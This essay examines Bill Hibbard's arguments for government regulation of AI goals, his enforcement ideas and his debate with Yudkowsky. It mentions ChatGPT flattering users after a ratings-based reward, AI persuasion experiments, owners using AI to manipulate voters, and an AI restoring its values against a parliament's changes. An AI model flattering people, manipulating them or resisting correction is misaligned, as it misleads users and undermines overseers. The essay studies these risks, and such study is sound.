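In November 2005 Adam Cohen wrote in the *New York Times* that Google should resist the temptation to keep and profit from its records of users' searches and email. Hibbard sent the paper a letter in reply, and a second one a week later when it had printed no letters on the subject. It printed neither, so he put both on his website. In *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Privacy Protection for Web Search*, Hibbard (2005) argued that users would want personally targeted services, that these would become the core business of the internet, and that if Google did not offer them, a competitor would and would take its place.

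Hibbard wanted government to regulate online services as it regulates other public infrastructure, because competition can push companies to use personal data even when they would all earn more if none did. Suppose two search companies each make a profit of 10 while both leave personal data alone. If one starts using the data, it makes 15 and the other drops to 3. If both use it, they make 8 each. Each company earns more by using the data whatever its rival does, so both end up with 8 instead of 10. A law that binds both companies can change these profits, but appeals to conscience can't. In August 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that competition was pushing Google to weaken its privacy standards, and Hibbard added a note claiming that his letters had predicted this. He advised Google to lobby loudly for mandatory standards close to its own long-standing practice, which would have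 protected both the company and its users.

Hibbard's argument suggests why customers' freedom to choose a company that respects privacy might not be enough. Each user gets the whole benefit of a personal service, while any one person's data adds almost nothing to the company's power over society. Customers can therefore each make a sensible choice and together give a company knowledge of nearly everybody.

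Oddly, Hibbard blamed monopoly in his 2003 column and competition in his 2005 letters. A company with a secure monopoly can act on its scruples, because no rival will take its customers if it forgoes some profit. But if it loses those scruples, its users have nowhere else to go. Google in 2005 was between monopoly and full competition, as the leading search engine with serious rivals. Breaking up a dominant company would help with the problem in the column but could worsen the one in the letters, so antitrust law alone would not have satisfied him.

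Hibbard returned to the subject in *Temptation*, a one-page paper that the AGI-09 workshop on the future of AI rejected. He wrote that Google's leaders seemed decent, but that a company would not choose the motto "Don't be evil" unless it felt the temptation. Google could use its knowledge of users to give them better services, but it would also be tempted to use it for law enforcement, political marketing and "social manipulation". He thought Baidu faced the same temptations in China.

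The paper next discusses robot soldiers, which leaders might use to seize the government, and then what he called "the big temptation". Rich and powerful people would want their own minds to occupy the largest artificial brains so that they could dominate our region of the universe for millions or billions of years. He feared that much of the public would see nothing wrong with this, since society already has enormous fortunes. The paper ends by asking Hollywood for hit films about small groups of people using AI to control everyone else, because the *Terminator* films had taught audiences to fear a war between machines and humanity instead. He offered a couple of plots from his own short stories.

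The following year he made the same point in an op-ed he submitted to the *New York Times*. A panel of the AAAI had advised telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values because it would be part of us, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had written that technology is essentially a form of service. Hibbard agreed that machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

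### Whose aims would the machine have?

Hibbard also described a way for machines to harm the public without anyone deciding that they should. He expected organisations to reward their machines for serving the organisations' interests, since that is what they pay for. He thought that companies might create minds whose only value was profit, and governments minds whose only value was political or military power. Human employees have consciences, and some refuse orders or talk to journalists, but a machine with a single goal would have no such reservations.

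Hibbard again drew a comparison with the mining companies, whose shareholders collect dividends and never see the people their mines poison. He expected the owners of superintelligent agents to be similarly detached from what their agents did. Suppose a company rewarded a machine for profit and gave it access to millions of customers. The machine might raise profits more cheaply by turning voters against a tax than by improving the product, and the directors would see only that profits had gone up. This is harder to prevent than deliberate abuse because there is no order for an investigator to find. It is one reason he later campaigned for companies to disclose what their AI systems are for.

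Hibbard's argument is weakest in assuming that a machine will take on its owner's aims. A machine learns from its reward, which may be a poor copy of what the owner wants. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed. Hibbard was right that the reward shapes how a machine treats the public, but OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, and the episode embarrassed the company. Yudkowsky took this idea much further and expected anyone who built a superintelligence for profit to lose control of it completely. With the weaker machines that exist now, a company can notice a bad result and retrain. It has less reason to do so when the result is good for the company and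 bad only for other people, which are the cases Hibbard had in mind.

### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have found that AI can change people's minds in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political question online, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, the researchers found no clear difference. This looks like good evidence for Hibbard, since GPT-4 had a clear advantage only when it knew something about the person.

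*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger project, suggests the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments covering 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. Training the models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point of opinion change. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

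If that result holds, a company can influence its users without knowing them well, and Hibbard was right about the danger but wrong about how it would work. Neither team tested what he described, though. They gave the models a few facts about each person, or what came up in a short conversation, not years of searches and private chats, which would provide a different kind of knowledge.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that argued for one of the candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Hackenburg and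 colleagues later compared AI with skilled humans in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. The AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because they involved real money.

A shift of a few points on a 100-point scale will leave most people's votes unchanged, but a few voters can decide a close election. If one voter in a hundred switches sides in an evenly divided electorate, the winner's margin is two percentage points. The practical limit on persuasion is getting people to listen, which participants in an experiment have already agreed to do. Most campaigns have to buy attention a few seconds at a time, while the owner of a popular chatbot already has its users' attention.

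In the American experiment, AI persuasion also worked in both directions, which is relevant to Hibbard's fear of permanent rule by a few. If every party can use an equally persuasive AI, much of the effect may cancel out. An owner gains a lasting advantage only by keeping the most persuasive AI, or access to the audience, from opponents. The earlier example of Standard Oil and the cars applies here, with access to the public in place of petrol.

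### Have owners used this power?

Hibbard noted in *Temptation* that national security threats are often judged by capabilities and intentions, and he thought a dangerous capability deserved attention even when the people who held it meant well. The experiments establish a capability for AI persuasion, but they provide no evidence that any owner has used it to stay in power, because researchers ran them and told participants afterwards what they had done.

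In February 2017 Hibbard linked to two articles about political propaganda, one of them on the billionaire Robert Mercer, and said they described what he feared most from AI. Mercer had funded Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to use data taken from Facebook to target voters by personality. After an investigation, the UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and that some of its own staff doubted how well they worked. Hibbard had added that the American left used such techniques too, better than the right in 2008 and 2012 and less well in 2016. Since both sides used the techniques and took turns winning, the techniques had not entrenched either side.

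Facebook's own influence is better documented. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Bond and colleagues estimated in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012) that this produced about 340,000 extra votes. Facebook showed the reminder to users regardless of party, but it could have shown it only to people likely to support one side, and outsiders would have struggled to notice.

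Chatbots have made this sort of interference simpler. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The change was so clumsy that users spotted it within hours, and there is no sign that it won anyone power. But one person with the right access could alter what a chatbot told the public about politics, without needing a model of any individual user.

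The Chinese government provides the clearest case of deliberate use. Since August 2023, its rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden them to produce content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The Communist Party uses this power to protect its own rule, as Hibbard expected governments to do, but it relies on censorship instead of arguments tailored to each person. This censorship does not require knowing who is asking. A chatbot may, for example, give no answer to a citizen who asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

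## What regulation did he propose, and could it have worked?

Hibbard wanted the law to set the basic goal of every powerful learning machine, instead of policing what each machine told the public. He had asked for such a law since 2001, but he wrote out a specific rule only in May 2003, when Yudkowsky challenged him to name one that a government could enforce. Yudkowsky said every supporter of AI regulation he had met had failed the same challenge. Hibbard replied in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* with a two-sentence rule requiring any machine that learns and runs above a certain speed to have human happiness as its only initial reward.

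The rule would have failed as written because its definitions cover ordinary databases and would permit a machine built to please a dictator. His ideas for finding illegal projects were better, and governments have since adopted some similar ones.

### Ban it, leave it alone or regulate it

Three days before the draft, Hibbard (2003) explained in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* why he rejected both a ban and unregulated development. He thought a ban was politically unlikely because AI would keep creating wealth and sparing people from work, so voters would struggle to agree on where to stop. He also thought it was technically impossible because ordinary progress in computing would make it easier to build an AI in secret, and a lasting ban would have to halt that progress worldwide.

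The technical argument against a ban also counts against regulation, since developers who can evade a ban can also evade inspectors. Hibbard partly answered this in 2005, arguing that lawful superintelligent machines would be good at detecting illegal ones and that public research money could help lawful projects outcompete the rest, whereas a ban provides neither advantage. But this works only if a lawful project is the first to build a superintelligent machine.

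His case against leaving AI unregulated assumed that governments would have time to react before machines became superintelligent, since otherwise no policy would matter. Given that time, he expected governments to regulate. Science fiction had prepared people to fear AI, so once machines began to surprise them, voters would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He also thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, because rich institutions would have reasons to build dangerous machines and even well-meaning ones might sacrifice safety for "mildly selfish motives".

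Hibbard (2006) raised the same problem with the Institute three years later, in *A question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Institute planned to build its AI first and take over the world before governments could respond. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its safe design without a government.

Hibbard called regulation the best of "a set of bad alternatives". He did not want it immediately, because he thought it would do more harm than good while researchers were still trying many approaches and none was close to real intelligence.

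### The draft rule, clause by clause

The rule applies to any "artifact" that learns. Hibbard did not define the term, so a data centre could count as one artifact or thousands. If each computer counts as a separate artifact, a company can stay below the speed limit while running thousands of them.

Hibbard defined learning as a change over time in how a system responds to inputs, which is far too broad. A bank's computer meets this definition because it reports a different account balance after a deposit. Spam filters, film recommendation systems and fraud detection meet it too. A chatbot is harder to classify, because its network usually stays fixed once training ends. Its owner could argue that the copies the public uses do not learn, and that the rule covers only the machines that trained them.

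Hibbard expected some of these problems. He allowed case-by-case exemptions for "mundane" learning programs that need a fast computer but could never become intelligent, with inspections to check how people used them. Because his definition was so broad, most large computing centres would have needed an exemption, and the office granting them would in effect have become the regulator. The test for exemption was also wrong for his purposes. A system that picks political advertisements for millions of people may never become intelligent, so it could qualify as mundane, yet it is close to what he feared from Google.

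Hibbard's proposed regulation would require a machine's "only initial reinforcement value" to be human happiness. The word "only" expresses most of his political aim because it excludes profit and military victory, but it also excludes accuracy. In Hibbard's own theory, a machine learns its model of the world through a reward for accurate prediction, and he listed that reward among the necessary ones in 2005 and 2008. Companies now build language models largely by training them to predict the next word of a text. A court that read the rule strictly would have had to outlaw all these models, whatever their owners intended. Hibbard's later papers contain a better clause that lets a machine seek accuracy but take more computing power only if it expects the improvement to make people happier overall.

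Hibbard wrote "initial" because he expected a machine to acquire more values as it learned. But the draft needed a rule about later changes, because an owner could pass inspection with a reward for happiness and then swap it for a reward for profit.

Finally, he defined happiness as the output of a program that recognises it in faces, voices and body language. Experts in human behaviour would train the program by supervised learning, showing it many examples labelled with the right answer. This definition has a legal advantage, because a court can test whether a program recognises a happy face but has no comparable way to test whether a machine is "friendly". Hibbard had complained that undefined terms in the Institute's guidelines would let wealthy organisations interpret them to suit themselves.

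His own draft has a worse gap of this kind, because it doesn't specify whose happiness counts. In his 2001 column, he demanded machines that love all humans, but the rule omits the word "all". It would therefore allow a company to please only its customers, or a dictator to please only himself. The draft also gives no method for weighing one person's happiness against another's. Hibbard supplied one in 2005, when he proposed that machines should try to help the least happy people most.

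Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy the definition by drugging people or by making vast numbers of tiny smiling figures. In a clarification on 30 May, Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that it would learn to connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Even if he was right about how such a machine would develop, the draft does not mention the long term and sets no discount rate, so a machine that favoured immediate pleasure would have complied with it.

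Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and he expected experts to produce a finished law much longer than his proposal. He argued for regulation on the grounds that doing without it would be dangerous.

### Which machines would it have covered?

Hibbard called the speed limit *N* and, based on experts' opinions, guessed that it might be 10^15 mathematical operations per second. He wanted it high enough to exempt programs such as weather models, most of which do not learn, and low enough to exclude machines significantly more intelligent than people.

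The table shows results for that value and two others. The lower, 10^11, comes from a "wild card" in his message, in which Goertzel's AI project Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with only that much computing power. The higher, 10^20, comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report computing clusters above that speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All speeds are approximate peak figures, and a "yes" assumes the machine is running a program that learns.

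| Machine | Operations per second | *N* = 10^11 | *N* = 10^15 | *N* = 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 console, on sale in 2003 | 6 × 10^9 | No | No | No |
| Good desktop PC, 2003 | 10^10 | No | No | No |
| Earth Simulator in Japan, the fastest computer of 2003 | 4 × 10^13 | Yes | No | No |
| AI processor in an iPhone 15 Pro | 3.5 × 10^13 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia H100, a single AI chip | 2 × 10^15 | Yes | Yes | No |
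| Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for games | 3 × 10^15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| El Capitan, a US government supercomputer | 1.8 × 10^18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 2 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2003, Hibbard's preferred limit would have covered no known computer, because the 500 fastest supercomputers together performed less than 4 × 10^14 operations per second that June. This suited Hibbard, who wanted to leave research unregulated until somebody made a breakthrough. Today the same limit would cover a gaming graphics card.

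The draft also does not define a mathematical operation. The games card performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers and more than 3 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise. The card is therefore well under the limit or well over it, depending on which operations are counted. AI programs can often use the less precise numbers, so a company and a regulator would have had good reason to disagree.

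Raising *N* to 10^20 would exempt gamers, but it would also miss anyone who found a more efficient program. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, ten years of progress would reduce the requirement about 33,000-fold. No single number can serve as the limit, because a regulator would have to raise it as computers improved and lower it as programs improved.

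### How he would have enforced it

Hibbard described a strict version of the regulation and a looser one. In the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit, apart from the mundane exemptions. He compared this project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Companies could contribute staff, and several designs could compete, as two types of bomb had in the Manhattan Project. The National Academies of Science and Engineering would oversee a review of every design. The looser version would also license private projects, with government inspectors working inside their design teams.

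Hibbard proposed monitoring chips and people to find illegal projects. Chips are everywhere, but few factories can make them. He suggested building a detector into every chip faster than *N*/*M* operations per second, where *M* is 1,000 or 10,000. With *N* at 10^15, the threshold would be 10^12 or 10^11. If the detector found that the chip was in a large cluster, working on a problem whose parts constantly exchange results, the chip would stop unless it had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected data centres.

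This proposal closely resembled the copyright chip he had attacked three months earlier. He acknowledged this and said he opposed the copyright version, but he did not explain why a government that could switch off uncertified computers would threaten free speech less than the film studios would. His best defence would have been the limit on speed, which was meant to exempt home computers.

That defence no longer holds. Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for pictures and sound at home, and noted predictions that chips would stop improving at about that speed. The phone in the table is 35 times faster, so under his rule shops could not have sold it openly.

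The detector requirement would also not have covered one of Hibbard's own wild-card scenarios, in which Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hired brilliant AI designers. Together the consoles would have run at about 6 × 10^15 operations per second, six times the limit. But each console was far too slow to need a detector, so no chip in the cluster would have switched itself off.

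He was right about the factories, though. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of the fastest ones to China, partly by setting limits on the speed of each chip. Smugglers have got some through, but the restrictions would have had little effect if anybody could build a chip factory.

His other method was to recruit informers. He argued that an ambitious AI project involves too many people to stay secret, and that outlaws take bribes, quarrel and turn each other in. The method requires police who are neither corrupt nor lazy, which was one reason he wanted a public movement to keep pressure on them.

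The strict version would also be dangerous because it would give one government the only legal superintelligence, and Hibbard himself expected governments to build machines that served political and military power. He relied on elections and an aggressive public movement to keep that government honest. The National Academies advise the US government but have no power to stop a president. Licensing private projects would be safer in this respect, because several organisations would have powerful machines, but corporations would control more of them.

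### His answers to the objections

The first objection Hibbard answered in his message of 26 May was that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs. He replied that governments employ very able people, and that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, who would not have to work everything out themselves. Drug companies already have to prove to a regulator that their medicines are safe. Inspectors would check a machine's values and whether its learning was accurate, without needing to follow its thoughts.

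This is a good answer for the machine he had in mind, whose reward is a separate part that an inspector can examine. It is weaker for today's neural networks, because a company can show an inspector how it trained one, but its own researchers cannot reliably tell what goals it has learned. If nobody can prove that a design is safe, a regulator who insists on proof has to refuse every licence. Hibbard came close to raising this problem on 11 May, when he cited nuclear power to show that officials can judge dangerous technology. He added that Americans, doubting its safety, had decided to stop building new plants, which means regulation had led to something close to the ban he considered impossible.

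Another objection was that regulation would slow honest projects and let an outlaw win. Hibbard thought outlaws would be slowed more, because they would have to hide large computers, network access and expert staff, while honest projects would have help from big companies and the state. He noted that the US defence budget was $0.4 trillion and world spending on information technology was $3 trillion, and he could imagine a federal AI project on that scale.

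This answer holds up fairly well for the first superintelligence, but not for long afterwards. Developers now train the most capable models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But a thief can copy a finished model without repeating the training, and more efficient programs let smaller projects catch up.

Regulation might increase the risk that an outlaw AI would destroy the world with self-replicating nanotechnology. Hibbard judged any such increase smaller than the probability of unsafe AI without regulation, which he put close to 1. He should have compared the increase with how much regulation would reduce the probability of unsafe AI. If regulation reduced it from 1 to 0.9, for example, the benefit would be 0.1. He did not estimate the reduction, and he admitted that regulation guaranteed nothing.

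He said least about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would continue to disappear and democracies would learn to cooperate. Failing that, he thought democracies might build a safe superintelligence first because they were richer. The trend he was counting on soon reversed. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights, recorded a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. China now has some of the world's leading AI companies. American companies have mostly stayed ahead, as he hoped, but a country under pressure to stay ahead is reluctant to impose inspections.

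Hibbard also addressed how people could regulate machines that design cleverer machines. He would trust any AI that a safe AI had designed, and expected safe AIs to check one another's work. This depends on the first AI being safe and on each generation passing its values on intact. If each generation had a 95% chance of doing so, the values would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Checks by independent AIs would improve those odds, unless the AIs all shared the same fault.

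### A mass movement

Hibbard thought governments would adopt and enforce his rule only if voters demanded it. In *Public Education and Control*, a chapter of his first book, Hibbard (2002) wrote that machines will serve everyone only if the public understands the issues and "asserts control" over their design. The following year he also proposed a government agency to monitor AI development. He wanted public monitoring of the people who taught young AIs, with screening like that for people in charge of a country's major weapons.

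Hibbard modeled his proposal on the campaigns for consumer safety and the environment. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), he pointed out that car and chemical companies remained profitable after governments required safety equipment and banned certain substances. He expected AI companies to remain profitable too. Machines that loved everybody would pursue profit less ruthlessly, but customers would still like them. He nevertheless expected the companies to fight for the right to choose their machines' values and to claim that regulation threatened the promise of wealth without work.

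Safety campaigns usually begin after a product has hurt people. About 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year when Congress passed the main car-safety law in 1966. Hibbard argued that AI campaigners could not wait for similar harm, because superintelligent machines, unlike cars, would be able to "dominate the debate over their own regulation". He therefore took as his model the ban on biological weapons, which governments had agreed to before any large-scale catastrophe, and hoped that concern about intelligent weapons would draw attention to commercial AI as well.

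This creates a problem of timing, because he wanted the movement to start early but predicted no serious demand for regulation until machines showed real intelligence. Campaigners could educate people first and push for laws later, but there might be little time to pass them. In 2005 he acknowledged that if the singularity came soon after the first intelligent machines, their owners might control the world before the public had settled on a policy. He hoped the slow rise he expected would prevent this, and he thought the long learning it required would be hard to hide.

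He also listed the issues that would compete for voters' attention. Machines could bring total unemployment or universal wealth, fewer dead soldiers or more wars, and perfect entertainment or addiction to it. Friendship with a conscious machine might upset people's beliefs about the soul. He expected the politics to be chaotic, and a movement would have to keep machine values on the agenda throughout.

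Hibbard also proposed treaties to spread both the regulation and the benefits of AI around the world. They would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, with inspections by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These inspections would be harder than nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, but a data centre training a model for medicine looks much like one training a model for war. AI inspectors would therefore have to examine the programs themselves, which few armies would allow.

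Hibbard wanted public involvement for more than practical control. The draft of 29 May ends with a section on the consent of the governed, where he wrote that people naturally resist changes that others force on them. He also argued that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity should respect it enough to ask for its consent.

### A contract for larger minds

The draft rule covers only artifacts, so it does not apply to a person with an enlarged brain or altered genes. Yet Hibbard had warned in 2002 that genetic engineering for greater intelligence was the greatest danger humanity faced. He thought it might arrive before intelligent machines and would be far easier than engineering people to be unselfish.

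His 2008 paper closed this gap by proposing that any mind, human or machine, wanting to be much more intelligent than a normal human must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The idea goes back to his 2001 column, and by 2005 he had described how it might work for someone who moved their mind into a machine. The person would keep their old behaviour at first, but new built-in values would gradually train the selfishness out of them.

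This contract is better than the draft rule because it specifies whose satisfaction counts and refers explicitly to the long term. It also does not depend on a processor's speed, although "significantly greater" intelligence would be no easier to measure.

But it requires control over what a citizen cares about, and liberal states have generally refused to demand that. A state can punish a rich man for theft without requiring him to love the poor. Hibbard could answer that nobody has to accept the enhancement. That choice might not feel very free to a worker competing for jobs with people who had accepted it, or to someone who would otherwise die of old age.

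The contract also has to come before the enhancement, while ordinary people still control the laws and the laboratories and can bargain. Once some minds are far more capable, the rest have nothing to offer them in return for good behaviour, and a person who has already bought a superior brain abroad has no reason to sign.

### Which parts have become law?

Legislators have since used computing power to decide which AI developers to regulate, as Hibbard suggested. Most count the total operations used to train a model, whereas he counted operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

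A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while the cluster of 100,000 chips in the table, working at half its top speed, would need about 12 days. A limit on the total operations used in training would therefore restrict the large developer without affecting the gamer, as Hibbard intended. More efficient programs could still undermine it.

These laws also contain provisions similar to other parts of his scheme. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which resembles his monitoring agency. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who expose catastrophic risks, whose role is similar to that of his informers. The same law begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be far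 smaller than the Manhattan Project. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to its source code.

Hibbard's political forecast was partly right. Politicians responded to public worry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before most voters had seen a machine that surprised them. The US federal government has relied more on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so it is much weaker than what Hibbard thought frightened voters would demand.

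None of these measures sets the goal a developer must give a machine. The AI Act comes closest, but it only requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for the regulator that state, where applicable, what the model is "designed to optimise for". A company could write "profit" there without breaking that rule. The Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, an area where Hibbard wanted a treaty.

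Some laws restrict the method Hibbard chose, in which machines would constantly read people's emotions to receive their reward. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that stops therapists from using AI to detect a client's emotions or mental state. Legislators worried about what employers and companies would do with such knowledge, as Hibbard had worried about what Google would do with it.

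China has gone further towards regulating goals. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft prohibited companies from designing them with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. A company that avoided these particular goals could still build its chatbot to make as much money as possible.

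## Why did the Singularity Institute reject his political approach?

The Institute thought a law about an AI's goals would be useless. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would depend on the builders' skill and hardly at all on their intentions, so he saw nothing for politicians to decide. He also expected the decisive machine to improve itself faster than any legislature could act, and he had a low opinion of legislatures. Hibbard thought this reasoning would let whoever paid for the computer choose the machine's goals.

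### Four criticisms of the guidelines

Hibbard was attacking a set of design documents. The Institute published a short list of recommendations, and Yudkowsky's longer *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the features he thought would make an AI benevolent. There, Yudkowsky predicted that if Congress tried to regulate AI, the result would be "completely unworkable". He counted instead on the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

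Hibbard's first and main criticism was that this meant trusting the good intentions of individuals. He expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas, but they would publish them, sell them or develop them as employees, and a government could seize them. The most powerful AI would run on a $5 billion computer, not a researcher's $5,000 one, and the owner of the big computer would choose the AI's goals. When members of SL4 discussed testimony to a congressional committee, they had treated regulation as interference with their own research. Hibbard thought they were wrong about whom a law would mainly restrain.

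His second criticism was that the recommendations did not define their key terms. The recommendations covered changes to an AI's "supergoal", the goal from which it derives all the others. They used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but left programmers or the AI itself to decide what these meant. An oil company could have followed every recommendation while defining a "valid" goal as one its board had approved.

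Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. A finished version, he wrote, would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knew how to perform. But he had never meant the guidelines to bind anyone who opposed them, and he expected to struggle to teach the method even to people who wanted to learn it. Hibbard was reading technical guidance as if it were a law, though that was partly his point, since the Institute had no law to propose.

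The third criticism concerned an AI's early life. The Institute's definition of friendliness required the AI to distinguish what all humans share, what varies between them, and what belongs to one personality, and then to work out a form of altruism from the first two. It could do this only after getting to know most of humanity, by which time it would already be superintelligent, so Hibbard asked what would guide it until then. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not act in the outside world. If it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto. This concedes a lot to Hibbard, because while the AI obeys its programmer, the programmer's employer controls it and might prefer to keep it that way.

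Hibbard's last criticism concerned the Institute's theory of intelligence, but it also bore on whether a law could make AI safe. The Institute's model of intelligence was Bayesian, meaning that a mind adjusts the probability of each belief as evidence arrives. Hibbard said this was not enough without sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was proposing non-Bayesian reasoning, which Yudkowsky compared to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard denied this. He was objecting that the guidelines treated ordinary parts of intelligence, such as understanding how one came to exist, as special safety features. In his view, any intelligent mind would understand such things, so designers needed to control only its basic values, and a law could specify those. The Institute wanted safety to come from the way an AI reasons about its values, which is much harder to write into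 a law.

Durant Schoon, a list member who defended Yudkowsky on 14 May, gave a good reason for the Institute's approach. If an AI understands where its values came from, it can rebuild them after somebody tampers with them. Hibbard replied that values can be derived only from other values. An AI needs some standard to judge whether its values are good, and whoever supplies that standard largely decides the answer. This is right, but it doesn't remove the advantage Schoon described. That advantage also poses a problem for a democracy, because an AI that restores its original values after a hacker changes them might also restore them after a parliament changes them.

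### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky answered the political criticism by arguing that a builder's intentions make no difference if the builder doesn't know how to give an AI a chosen goal. With enough computing power, such a builder might still create a powerful AI by brute force. The AI would then pursue something nobody had chosen, whether the builder had wanted profit, military victory or universal happiness. He wrote that people who argue about an AI's values in that situation are arguing over "who gets to commit suicide".

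Yudkowsky thought that a builder who did understand how to give an AI any set of values could give it a set that represents humanity. He thought fair arrangements were easy to think of, and that the hard part was finding a working design for a Friendly AI. He also thought it would be wrong for one civilisation to impose its morality on the next billion years. He noted that women and black people couldn't vote in the United States only a century earlier, and that later generations would probably find the present just as barbaric. A competent builder would therefore give the AI the human capacity for moral improvement instead of the builder's own opinions. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered Friendly AI design would use it for something "small and mean".

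The case of the ignorant builder is the stronger half of the argument. It gives everyone, including a selfish company, a reason to solve the technical problem before arguing over the benefits. The case of the competent builder is weaker because it infers what a builder would do from what it could do. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. They understood the bomb as well as anyone but did not control it, and Truman probably never saw the petition. Hibbard expected AI researchers to be in the same position.

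Yudkowsky also wrote that anyone capable of building a Friendly AI would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and so find a way to cooperate. In the game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Players have a reason to cooperate when the other side can respond. A company about to switch on the first superintelligence would face a public that could not respond in a comparable way, so understanding the game would not by itself give the company a reason to share.

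Builders might also learn to give an AI some goals before they can give it others. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page edited by Yudkowsky, recommends his plan for representing humanity only to someone "extremely confident" of being able to give an AI complicated goals. If some goals are harder to specify than others, a builder might learn to make an AI obey its owner before learning to make one that represents humanity. During that period, people would have strong reasons to fight over who owned the AI.

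### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics depended on a mistaken picture of AI. He listed six assumptions behind it and rejected them all. Hibbard answered him point by point on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence means understanding the long-term effects of one's actions. |
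| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same designs. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms. Important algorithms have never stayed secret for long, and powerful organisations will have the essential ones. |
| There will be no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses how to train young AIs and how AIs will evolve. |
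| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | They already regulate nuclear power. Regulating AI will not be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it. |
| Officials can identify design choices that affect who benefits, and society gains more by contesting those choices than it loses by interfering with more competent builders. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

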